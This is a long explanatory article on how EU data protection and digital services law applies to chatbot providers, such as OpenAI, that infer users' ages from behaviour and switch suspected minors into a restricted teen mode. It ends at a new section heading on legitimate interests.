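# Legal limits on profiling users to decide how an AI treats them

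## What counts as profiling a user, and which EU laws apply when an AI does it?

In European Union (EU) law, profiling is the automated use of data about a person to evaluate or predict something about them. AI chatbot providers do this when their software infers from a user's behaviour what kind of person they probably are, then changes what the chatbot will say to them. Age is the most disputed trait, because lawmakers want online services to protect people under 18 and most services do not know which of their users are minors.

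Suppose two users of the same chatbot, one aged 34 and the other 15, ask how to lose five kilos. The 34-year-old gets a calorie target and a meal plan. The 15-year-old gets a more cautious answer, without numbers, and a suggestion to talk to a parent or doctor. Both entered an adult's date of birth when they opened their accounts, and neither has shown proof of age. The answers differ because the provider's software has classed the first account as probably an adult's and the second as probably a minor's, and has moved the second into teen mode, a restricted version of the service for users believed to be under 18. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already runs an age prediction system of this kind.

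Many people would approve of the result. The legal difficulty is that the software has to examine everyone to find the 15-year-old, and it profiles the 34-year-old just as thoroughly.

### From signals to a profile

The basic definitions are in Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". An online identifier such as an account number can be enough to make someone identifiable, even without a name. The information does not have to be true or come from the person it is about. The label "probably under 18" on an account is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong.

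The controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means of the processing", alone or jointly with others. For the two users above, that is the chatbot's provider. But if a firm builds a homework app on another company's AI model and decides for itself to sort pupils by age, that firm is the controller for the sorting. The model's owner may then be only a processor, a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf.

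Article 4(4) defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, for example by analysing that person's interests or predicting how he or she will behave. Age prediction, which means estimating age from account data and behaviour, fits when one follows it through its three steps:

1. The provider collects signals, such as the hours at which an account is active and the topics its user raises. Collection is already processing of personal data under Article 4(2).
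2. Software turns the signals into a trait, here a probability that the user is under 18. This is the profiling proper: it is automated, it runs on personal data, and it evaluates something about a person.
3. The provider changes the treatment by switching the account to teen mode.

Step two already meets the definition of profiling. A provider that guessed its users' ages and never acted on the guesses would still be profiling them. Users notice step three, when the provider acts on its guesses, and that step also makes further rules apply.

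Article 4(4) does not list age among its examples, which run from performance at work and health to interests, behaviour and location, but the words "in particular" show that the list is open. Age is an existing fact rather than a forecast, but Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)* interprets the term as covering the analysis of existing characteristics as well as the prediction of future behaviour, and the wording ("analyse or predict") supports this interpretation. The important point is that the provider estimates the user's age instead of looking it up. Sorting accounts by the birth dates that users typed in would be much harder to call profiling, because it involves hardly any evaluation.

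None of this makes age prediction illegal, because the GDPR sets conditions on profiling but does not ban it in general. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which unites the national data protection authorities, takes the same approach in its *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025). Under that statement, a service that checks ages needs a legal basis, meaning one of the six grounds for processing personal data in Article 6 GDPR. Outright prohibitions are narrower. Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, uses the GDPR's definition of profiling and forbids online platforms to show profiling-based advertisements to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Other uses of a profile fall under other provisions.

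The question for the two users is therefore under what conditions the provider may guess their ages and act on the guess. The EDPB's view is that age assurance should not give services additional means to identify, locate, profile or track people. A method that finds minors by profiling everybody is hard to reconcile with that view.

### Three ways to establish a user's age

Behaviour is only one source of information about age. The EDPB uses "age assurance" for any method of determining a person's age or age range, whatever the level of certainty. It adopts three main categories, self-declaration, age estimation and age verification, from a 2024 research report for the European Commission.

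In self-declaration, the user states an age or a date of birth and nobody checks it. Both users in the example did this, and one of them lied. The EDPB observes that this method's reliability depends mostly on the user's goodwill.

Age estimation yields a probable age or age range. Software may analyse a selfie or the user's behaviour, and the behavioural method is called age prediction. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) uses "estimation" only for biometric methods, which work from the face, voice or bodily movement, and calls the behavioural kind "age inference". A selfie is new data that the user must hand over, usually knowingly. Age prediction, by contrast, can run on conversations the provider already has, and a user who stays in the adult version may never learn that it took place.

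Age verification establishes age with high certainty from an identity document or another verified source. Lueks and colleagues describe two methods. Users can present a document directly, often with a selfie or video to show that its owner is present, or they can ask a body that already knows them, such as a bank or government agency, to confirm their age. Both methods can exclude people. German law, for instance, requires an identity document only from the age of 16, so a 15-year-old might not have one. Whoever checks a document also learns far more than the user's age. One remedy is an age token, a digital proof only that its holder is over or under a certain age. In the arrangement the EDPB describes, a third party checks the user's age and issues the token, and the service sees only the result.

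Providers can combine these methods. For example, a service might predict every user's age from behaviour, then offer verification to adults wrongly classed as minors (false positives). The legal assessment has to cover both steps, because these adults hand over a document only as a result of the prediction.

### Four laws and their enforcers

Four EU laws can bear on the two conversations, and complying with one of them does not excuse a provider from the others.

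The GDPR governs the personal data, meaning the signals and the inferred age, and whatever the provider does with them. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU, even for free, or monitor behaviour that takes place there. It therefore covers a free chatbot run from California if it is offered to people in the EU. Independent national authorities enforce the GDPR. According to *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, a business deals with a single authority under the "one-stop shop", that of the member state where it has its main establishment, and the authorities concerned cooperate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). A separate 2025 regulation sets common procedures for cross-border cases, intended to make them faster.

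The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, governs online intermediaries, including services that store and spread their users' material. It is the main source of the duty to protect the 15-year-old. Article 28(1) requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for a high level of privacy, safety and security. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (Coimisiún na Meán, *Online platforms*) take on further duties once the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which has until January 2027 to meet those duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox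 under stricter rules*). The Commission alone enforces the extra duties of the largest services. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators, such as Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, supervise the smaller services established in their countries.

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products. It binds any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act prohibits some practices, imposes heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and sets transparency duties for systems that interact with people, including chatbots. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems have been postponed until 2 December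 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Amendments in force since July 2026, whose text is on EUR-Lex, give the AI Office, a department of the Commission, exclusive competence to enforce the AI Act in two cases. The first is where the same provider developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The second is where the AI system forms part of a designated very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both descriptions. The homework app built on another company's model would normally meet neither, so a national market surveillance authority would supervise it. There are exceptions for certain sectors, such as law enforcement and the administration of justice. A national authority that suspects a provider within the AI Office's remit can ask the Office to look into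 the matter, and the Office must tell it within four months whether it will act.

Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, the oldest of the four laws, a company generally needs consent to store information on a user's phone or computer, or to read information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. If the provider's app reads the phone's settings or identifiers to help guess the 15-year-old's age, the directive applies to the reading and the GDPR to the guess. Each member state chooses who enforces the directive, and some have chosen the data protection authority while others have chosen the telecoms regulator. The GDPR's one-stop shop does not cover the directive.

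Two of these enforcers may examine the same teen mode. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) tell authorities to consult each other when this happens, partly to avoid contradictory rulings and partly to respect the principle against punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

These laws may also change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments sit, announced its position on a package that would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

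### How much weight each text carries

Much of what follows for the two users comes from documents that are not law in the strict sense, so their rank matters.

Statutes are the highest legal authority considered here. The GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act are regulations. A regulation is, in the GDPR's closing words, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so national courts apply its text as it stands. A directive, such as the ePrivacy Directive, binds member states to a result and takes effect mainly through their national laws, which differ. Statutes also open with recitals, which are numbered paragraphs of reasoning. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. This distinction matters for minors because the GDPR's statement that certain fully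 automated decisions should not concern a child appears only in recital 71, not in any article.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets the statutes, and its interpretations bind regulators and national courts. In September 2025, it affirmed that pseudonymised data, which has had directly identifying details removed, can be personal data in certain circumstances, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. A provider that strips names from chat logs before predicting users' ages therefore cannot assume that the GDPR no longer applies. The legislature can respond to a ruling by changing the statute, but regulators cannot.

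EDPB guidelines rank lower. They don't bind courts or companies, and a provider may argue that the EDPB has misread the law. Doing so is risky because the authorities that agree the guidelines also investigate and fine companies. It is worth checking whether an EDPB document is a consultation draft or a final version, and whether it contains guidelines or a binding decision. The guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, for example, went out for consultation in September 2025 and became final a year later. The EDPB can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree about a case, as it did in 2023 over TikTok's treatment of children.

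Commission guidelines have a similar status under the DSA. The guidelines on Article 28(1) encourage effective age assurance for high-risk services. Lueks and colleagues conclude that this makes age checks recommended, "maybe even politically expected", but not an outright legal obligation. The distinction matters less for very large platforms, because the Commission also enforces the DSA against them.

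The Commission's and the EDPB's guidelines can be in tension. The Commission encourages platforms to identify minors. The EDPB accepts that Article 28 can support some processing for that purpose, but holds that platforms should not permanently store a user's estimated age or age range based on that article alone. Neither body outranks the other on this point, and until the Court of Justice rules on it, a provider that uses age prediction has to satisfy both.

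## How does an AI service work out that a user is probably under 18?

A provider that uses age prediction has to decide which signals to examine and how likely it must be that a user is under 18 before it changes the service. OpenAI has described its system for ChatGPT in several posts and help pages, which explain most of the process an account goes through but omit the figures that would show how well it works.

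### What the software examines

OpenAI launched its age prediction system for ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. The launch post, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), names four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its user is typically active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the "general topics" a user talks about. OpenAI presents both lists as examples, so the system may use other signals.

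No single signal proves much, so the software has to weigh signals together. An account that is silent on weekday mornings, busy from four until ten, and full of questions about quadratic equations probably belongs to a pupil, but the account of a maths tutor, or of a parent who helps with homework after work, would look much the same. Models of this type usually learn how much weight to give each signal from accounts whose users' ages the provider already knows, or thinks it knows. OpenAI does not explain where it gets such examples, how much each signal counts, or how far back into an account's history the software looks. It does say that running the system shows which signals improve accuracy, and that it uses this to keep refining the model.

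Topics are the most intrusive signal on the list. Software can log hours of use without reading messages, but it has to process what users write to identify the topics, and people write to chatbots about their illnesses and marriages as well as their homework. The phrase "general topics" suggests that the age model receives broad labels rather than the messages themselves, but OpenAI has not said so explicitly. If the model receives the messages, the prediction uses more personal data.

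OpenAI puts users who give an age between 13 and 17 straight into teen mode, without needing a prediction. Users who give an adult's age are still subject to age prediction, which OpenAI calls "an extra safety check". The system could therefore catch a 15-year-old who entered a false date of birth, but a 34-year-old who entered a true one cannot rely on it to be treated as an adult.

### From a prediction to a different chatbot

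The software repeats its age prediction, so an account that has always had the adult version can move into teen mode if a later prediction differs. When this happens, OpenAI keeps the account active, emails the user, and shows a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. Users can see their age category in the account settings but cannot edit their date of birth there. OpenAI does not say how often the software repeats the prediction.

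Users also get the restricted treatment when the software knows too little about them. At the launch, OpenAI announced that it would default to "a safer experience" when it was unsure of a user's age or had incomplete information. It does the same for people who use ChatGPT without logging in, according to OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a set of proposals for European lawmakers. The rule follows from a priority the company had announced earlier, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), to put teen safety before privacy and freedom when its principles conflict. As a result, some adults will be restricted even though they have done nothing that looks young, for instance because their account is new and has little history to predict from.

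Teen mode has changed since January. At first it reduced exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI replaced this with a fuller product, which its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents as a tool for learning. If the software detects that a teenager seems to want a shortcut through an assignment, it steers them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and works through the steps. Teenagers or their parents can set hours when Study Mode is on by default.

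The August version's new rules also bar the chatbot from using romantic language, fostering emotional dependence, or suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that it should not call itself a friend either. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break than adults do, and OpenAI shows no advertisements in their accounts. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can manage some settings and receive safety notifications in a few high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations.

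For the 34-year-old who wants to lose five kilos, a wrong prediction could therefore mean a more guarded answer about dieting. The chatbot would also decline to play a character in a love story, and it may answer a request for a quick solution with a question. Most of these losses are modest, and they are easier to accept for someone who knows why the chatbot has changed. Users whose accounts have moved at least learn this from the email and the prompt.

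### The way out through Persona

An adult in teen mode can leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both. The ID must show the user's full name, date of birth and face, but users may cover any identity numbers. If Persona asks for both, it compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. OpenAI states that Persona deletes the images within seven days of verification and that OpenAI never receives them. OpenAI receives a date of birth or, in its words, "an age prediction".

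That last phrase suggests that a selfie alone produces a second age estimate, this time from the face. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* describes the arrangement as biometric age verification "in large-language camouflage". The description is harsh, since most users will never reach the selfie step, but it does fit those whose age the software gets wrong. An adult of 19 who looks 16 may still have to produce a document.

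At launch, OpenAI promised that users wrongly classed as under 18 would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Under the current, narrower terms, adults can verify their age at any time if a later prediction moved them out of the adult version, but anyone else has to check whether the option is available for their account. Some mobile app users see the option even though they are not eligible, because of a fault that OpenAI is still fixing. If a check fails, the teen protections may stay in place, and a user who fails too many times has to contact support.

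Verification also ends the profiling, because OpenAI does not run age prediction on an account once its user has verified. Users who object to being profiled can therefore buy their way out with a selfie or a document. Even this exchange is not open to everyone. According to OpenAI, the settings do not show the verification option for accounts already identified as 18 or older. An adult whom the software has classed correctly thus seems to have no button for stopping the predictions, and would have to object by email. (Whether the law entitles misjudged users to more than this is a question about automated decisions, treated below.)

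Age verification can also correct the opposite error, where a minor is treated as an adult. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that someone who is still under 18 when the protections disappear can verify their age to keep them. Few 15-year-olds who lied about their birth date are likely to do so. Adults in teen mode have a reason to complain and minors in the adult version mostly do not, so OpenAI will hear far more about adults mistaken for minors than about minors mistaken for adults.

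### The delayed European rollout

OpenAI's January launch of age prediction left out the European Union. The company wrote that it would arrive there "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements", but didn't name the requirements. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported the same timetable that day. Four months later, OpenAI's European blueprint still described the system as coming to the EU "soon". ChatGPT for Teens began its global rollout on 18 August, and OpenAI expected to finish it within two weeks. When the rollout began, Notebookcheck found that the sentence about the coming weeks was still on the help page and noted that OpenAI had not yet delivered.

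By late November 2026, OpenAI had removed the sentence from that page without adding a statement that the rollout had taken place. There are some signs that the rollout has happened or soon will. On the same page, OpenAI now tells users in Italy, an EU member state, that verifying with Persona exempts them from age prediction, an exemption that would be pointless if OpenAI did not intend to predict ages there. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists estimating a user's age, "to give you an age-appropriate experience", among the company's purposes for using personal data. Neither text confirms that the system is running in Italy or any other member state.

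OpenAI has asked European lawmakers to favour this approach. Its blueprint proposes that AI companies use "privacy-protective, risk-based" tools to tell teenagers from adults, with as little sensitive data as possible, and that the law require a protective default wherever a provider cannot determine a user's age with enough confidence. It also suggests that providers might get ages from operating systems or app stores where possible, which would reduce the need to study conversations. OpenAI has an interest in rules that match what it has already built, though that does not make the proposals wrong.

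### Italy's separate arrangements

In Italy, a user may have to prove their age whatever the software infers about them. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), an order from the Garante, the country's data protection authority, set conditions for ChatGPT's return after its suspension there in 2023. If OpenAI reactivated the service, it had to put an age gate in front of every user connecting from Italy, including those already registered. The gate was to exclude minors based on the age they declared, and a plan for further tools was due by the end of May 2023.

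The current system requires users to do more than state their age. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that the law in some locations requires users to verify their age before they continue, and that in Italy, Persona may ask for a selfie, an identity document or both. If users who receive a notice miss its deadline, OpenAI may restrict their access or deactivate their account.

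To recover a deactivated account, the user has to pass a check run by a different company, Stripe. Adults complete the check themselves. For users aged 13 to 17, a parent or guardian must complete it, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*. Passing the Stripe check restores access but does not change the age status that ChatGPT uses for teen mode. An Italian adult whom the software has misjudged as under 18 and who has missed the deadline may therefore have to verify twice, with Stripe to get the account back and with Persona to have the restrictions removed.

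The Italian procedure is more transparent than age prediction because people know when they are handing over a passport. It also requires far more from adults whose age was never in doubt. A 34-year-old in Milan who receives a required notice cannot keep using the service with teen protections, as someone elsewhere could after a wrong prediction.

### What other providers have described

Several other companies infer age from behaviour, and the consequences for the user differ more than the signals do. Google announced in July 2025 that YouTube would estimate US users' ages from the kinds of videos they search for and watch and from the age of the account, regardless of the birth date they gave. Adults wrongly given a teenager's settings can correct this with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie.

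In April 2025, Meta began looking for American Instagram accounts that list an adult's birthday but probably belong to teenagers, and moving them into its teen settings. The company had earlier said its software uses clues such as birthday messages from friends that mention an age. Other people's messages can therefore reveal a user's age even when the user is careful not to.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, closed its main product, open-ended conversations, to under-18s in November 2025. It announced that it would check ages by combining its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. Anthropic goes further and allows only adults to use its chatbot Claude. In December 2025 the company described software that flags users who mention in conversation that they are minors. It then reviews the flagged accounts and disables those it confirms belong to minors. It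 was also developing a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) to detect subtler signs that a user is under 18.

An adult whom YouTube mistakes for a minor loses some videos and settings. An adult misjudged by Character.AI loses the conversations they came for, and one misjudged by Anthropic could lose their account. An error rate that is tolerable for one service might therefore be far too high for another. Google, Meta, Character.AI and Anthropic gave no error rates in these announcements.

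### What is known about accuracy

OpenAI has published no error rate for age prediction either. The launch post and help page contain no figures for the share of minors the software catches or the share of adults it misjudges, and nothing on whether it is less accurate for some groups, such as adults with learning disabilities or people writing in a second language. The company says only that "age prediction is not perfect". It has added evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, but it describes these as tests of how the models respond to sensitive requests. They measure whether teen mode works as intended, not whether the right users are placed in it.

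The company could not get a reliable error rate by counting successful appeals. Suppose 10,000 people leave teen mode through Persona in a month. That would prove at least 10,000 errors among adults, but it would leave out adults who accepted the restrictions or refused to photograph their passport. It would also show almost nothing about minors in the adult version. A proper test needs a sample of accounts whose users' true ages are known independently of the prediction, including many users close to 18.

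Research on blogs suggests how well software can estimate age from writing. In *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging*, Schler, Koppel and colleagues (2006) trained software on the posts of about 19,000 bloggers to sort them into three age bands by vocabulary and style. It placed about 76% in the right band and was about 87% accurate at telling teenagers from people in their twenties. However, the researchers had left out bloggers aged 18 to 22 to make the youngest band (13 to 17) easier to separate from the next (23 to 27). A chatbot provider has to classify users aged 18 to 22 too, and most adults mistaken for minors would probably be in that group.

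Language models need no special training to infer a user's age from what they write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, got about 85% of the attributes right on its first guess, in a small fraction of the time and at a small fraction of the cost of human investigators. Often no comment stated the attribute, and the model inferred it from phrasing and passing references.

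That experiment is stronger evidence about privacy than about age checks. Human annotators determined the correct answers by reading the profiles, so the score partly measures agreement between the model and people looking at similar clues. The researchers also chose users whose comments revealed personal information, which many accounts do not. The 85% figure is an average over eight attributes and does not isolate the line between 17 and 18. Present models are much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023 and would probably do better, but a provider still cannot take the figure as the accuracy of its own teen mode. The study does show that ordinary writing reveals a good deal that its author never meant to disclose, and that a model that can infer age can infer income or a home town from the same messages.

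### Why a small error rate can affect many adults

In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its software flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. If the provider required stronger evidence before flagging anyone, the software would flag 60% of the minors and 1% of the adults.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
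| Minors flagged | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 13% |

At the looser threshold, a third of the people in teen mode are adults, even though the software misjudges only one adult in twenty, because there are nine times as many adults as minors. In general, if *p* is the share of minors among all users, *c* the share of minors caught and *f* the share of adults wrongly flagged, then adults make up *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*) of everyone flagged. If only 5% of the accounts belonged to minors and the software's error rates stayed the same, adults would be just over half of those in teen mode. An error rate measured on one service is therefore not enough to predict the share of adults in teen mode on another service with older users.

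The stricter threshold wrongly flags 36,000 fewer adults but misses 30,000 more minors. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but with any given software the provider can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. OpenAI's rule of defaulting to the safer version when in doubt suggests a looser threshold, which protects more minors but leaves more adults to choose between a restricted service and a selfie. A policy that begins with data the provider already holds can therefore end with the collection of tens of thousands of faces and documents.

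A single accuracy figure would obscure these differences. The looser setting classifies 94.5% of the million accounts correctly and the stricter one 95.1%, even though the stricter one misses four times as many minors. Software that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate, because 90% of the accounts belong to adults.

Repeated predictions would misclassify more adults. Suppose the provider uses the stricter threshold and runs a new prediction every month. If each month's errors were independent, the software would put about 11% of adults in teen mode at least once within a year, or roughly 102,000 people instead of 9,000. Real errors are not independent, because the same tutor will look like a pupil every month, so the true number would be between the two. It depends on how often the software makes predictions and how much they vary for the same person, and OpenAI has published neither.

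## What legal basis can a provider rely on to infer a user's age?

Predicting a user's age always involves processing personal data, so a provider needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) GDPR before making the first prediction. Two of them hardly fit, because "vital interests" covers emergencies and "public task" is for bodies with official functions. The other four are consent, contract, legal obligation and legitimate interests. None ranks above the others, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, but users' rights depend on which one the provider chooses. Users can withdraw consent, and they can object to processing based on legitimate interests. They can do neither when the provider relies on a legal obligation.

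### Consent and the users who refuse

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. If the provider asked both users for consent to estimate their ages from how they use the chatbot, the 34-year-old might agree or refuse. The 15-year-old entered a false date of birth to get the adult version, so they would have a strong reason to refuse.

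The provider would then have to decide what happens to people who refuse consent. If it left them in the adult version, it would miss many of the minors it was looking for. If it closed their accounts, nobody's consent would be freely given. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided by the Court of Justice in 2023, concerned Facebook's practice of combining users' Facebook data with data about their activity on other websites and apps. The Court held that users must be able to refuse processing that the contract does not require without having to give up the service entirely. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative without that processing, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

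The provider could also put everyone who refuses into teen mode. That would protect the 15-year-old, but an adult could argue that a chatbot with teen restrictions is not equivalent to the adult one. The argument would be weaker if adults had another way to prove their age. In its statement on age assurance, the EDPB asks services to offer viable alternatives to users who cannot or do not wish to use a particular method. OpenAI offers some accounts the Persona check as an alternative to prediction, but someone who dislikes being profiled may object even more to photographing a passport.

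Consent is easier to use for advertising than for age prediction. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) makes personalised advertisements depend on consent, and free users who refuse can choose generic advertisements, or no advertisements with tighter usage limits. OpenAI loses some revenue when users refuse, whereas letting them refuse age prediction could leave a child in the adult version.

Under Article 8 GDPR, when an online service offered directly to children relies on consent, a child can consent alone from the age of 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. Ireland kept 16 and France chose 15, so a 15-year-old could consent alone in France but would need a parent's consent in Ireland. For younger children, the provider must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent has agreed. A provider that relied on consent would therefore need to know a user's age before it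 could lawfully estimate it. The EDPB (2025) accepted in the consultation draft of its guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR that asking for a year of birth may be enough in low-risk situations. But providers use age prediction because they do not trust the birth dates that users type in.

### Why the contract does not stretch that far

Most users have a contract with the provider. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, people form one when they accept the terms or use the service. Article 6(1)(b) GDPR permits the processing necessary to perform that contract.

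The Court of Justice interprets "necessary" strictly. In the *Meta* case it held that the processing must be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to what the contract promises the user. The company must be able to show that it could not deliver the main subject of the contract without the processing. Processing does not qualify just because it is useful or the terms mention it. The Court doubted that even personalised content met this test, because Facebook could offer a social network without it.

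*Mousse* (C-394/23), decided in January 2025, applied the test to a much smaller piece of data, the customer's title. SNCF Connect, which sells French railway tickets, required online customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, an association that fights discrimination, complained to the French data protection authority, which accepted the practice because addressing customers by title was customary. The Court disagreed because the contract was for a train journey and the railway could have greeted its customers in neutral words.

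The judges also considered a better reason for asking, that some night trains have compartments reserved for one sex. They held that this could not justify collecting the titles of all customers, including those who travel by day. The same reasoning would apply to a provider that examines every account to treat a minority of users differently.

Age prediction would probably fail this test for a general chatbot. A chatbot can explain how to lose five kilos without knowing the user's age, and ChatGPT operated for more than three years before OpenAI launched age prediction. Adding "age-appropriate answers" to the terms would not help, given what the Court held about such clauses. The case is stronger for a homework app that parents buy because it adapts to their child's age, although the provider could ask the parents for the child's age instead of inferring it.

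The contract is also least likely to be valid for minors, the users that age inference is meant to identify. Article 8(3) GDPR does not affect national rules on minors' contracts, and OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. A 15-year-old who signed up without that permission, using a false birth date, may not be bound by the terms.

### Legal obligation and Article 28 of the DSA

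Article 6(1)(c) GDPR covers processing that a controller needs to carry out to comply with the law. For age prediction, the obvious candidate is Article 28 of the DSA, which obliges online platforms to protect minors. But Article 28(3) says that platforms do not have to process additional personal data to assess whether a user is a minor. At first sight this rules the basis out, because processing that the DSA expressly does not require can hardly be necessary to comply with it.

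The EDPB is more permissive in the final version of its guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, adopted on 17 September 2026. It accepts that Article 28(1) and (2) can supply the legal basis if the processing is necessary and proportionate, which the controller must prove. This position makes sense if one separates the result the DSA requires, a high level of protection, from the means, which it does not prescribe. If a service cannot achieve that protection without estimating ages, the estimate is necessary even though no article mentions it. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this interpretation.

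Age prediction produces new personal data, the label "probably under 18", even when it uses only the conversations and the log of active hours already on the provider's servers. A provider would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that age prediction uses no "additional" data.

The EDPB's 2025 draft is clearer about what a provider has to prove. The EDPB asked platforms to start with the risks their service poses to minors, and to rely on this basis only if no less intrusive measure would be as effective. It pointed out that a platform can know it has young users without estimating anyone's age, for example because its terms allow them. A platform can also protect all users to the same standard, so that it does not need to tell minors from adults. Where the risks are low, it may be enough to ask users to confirm that they are above a certain age, with further checks if there is doubt.

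For a chatbot, this means assessing each feature separately. The provider could give everyone the cautious answer about dieting, though the 34-year-old would then not get a calorie target. Taking the same approach to sexual role play would remove it for all adults. The case for estimating ages is therefore stronger where the provider would otherwise have to withdraw something that adults may legitimately want. It is weakest for the many accounts whose owners only ask about spreadsheets and recipes. In a similar example from the EDPB's statement on age assurance, a service would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality if it checked every user's age for all its content, even content that is suitable for everyone and free of risk.

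All this assumes that Article 28 binds the provider. It applies to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. (The discussion of the DSA below covers whether a chatbot can also be a platform.) If Article 28 does not apply, the provider could try to rely on Article 35, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce the risks they create and lists age verification as a possible measure. But Article 35 does not require every measure it lists, so the provider would still have to show why it needed age verification.

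### Identity documents and stored ages

Even where Article 28 supplies a legal basis, the EDPB says that platforms relying on that article alone should avoid methods that allow "unambiguous online identification" of their users and should not permanently store a user's estimated or verified age or age range.

The draft's example of the first was a request for a government-issued ID, which Persona may ask for when an adult wants to leave teen mode. OpenAI never receives the ID, but its privacy policy describes age-checking companies as service providers acting on its instructions, so OpenAI remains responsible for their processing. Persona may also pass on a date of birth, which is more than OpenAI needs to choose between two versions of a chatbot. The draft advised against verifying exact dates where an age range would do. OpenAI would be safer with another basis for this step, and consent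 is plausible wherever the check is truly optional.

The draft recommended that platforms store only whether a user meets the conditions for using the service. In a chatbot with two versions, that record would be a setting such as "teen mode: on", which still shows that the user is probably under 18. The limit therefore has more effect on other data the provider might keep, such as the probability score, earlier predictions, or a note that the user seems to be about 15.

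The EDPB received 33 contributions when it consulted on the draft in autumn 2025, including 18 from companies and business associations and five from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), according to its report on the consultation. Business respondents concentrated on practical matters, including age assurance and the rules on automated decisions. Some contributors objected to the storage limit, arguing that platforms cannot keep settings suited to children as they grow if they may not store an age or age range. This argument has some merit, because a provider that stores only the setting cannot tell when the 15-year-old will turn 18 and has to ask or predict again. The limit is intended to reduce the data the provider holds, but it could lead the provider to profile the same person more often.

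The NGOs called for stricter standards on profiling and minors and for clear limits on surveillance technologies, but they also worried about too little protection. 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, objected that the draft seemed to attribute most of the risk minors face to the measures companies take to protect them. ECPAT (2025), a network of organisations working against the sexual exploitation of children, considered effective age assurance necessary but warned that invasive checks of faces or identity documents could breach the principles of proportionality and data minimisation. This warning was close to the EDPB's own position.

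In response, the EDPB acknowledged in the final version that a legal basis outside the DSA may justify storing an age or age range. Contributors had also asked it to align the text with the Commission's guidelines on minors, and it added references to them. It kept its warning against relying on Article 28 alone. A provider that wants to keep more than a setting therefore needs a second legal basis, which for most providers is most likely to be legitimate interests.

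### Legitimate interests, step by step

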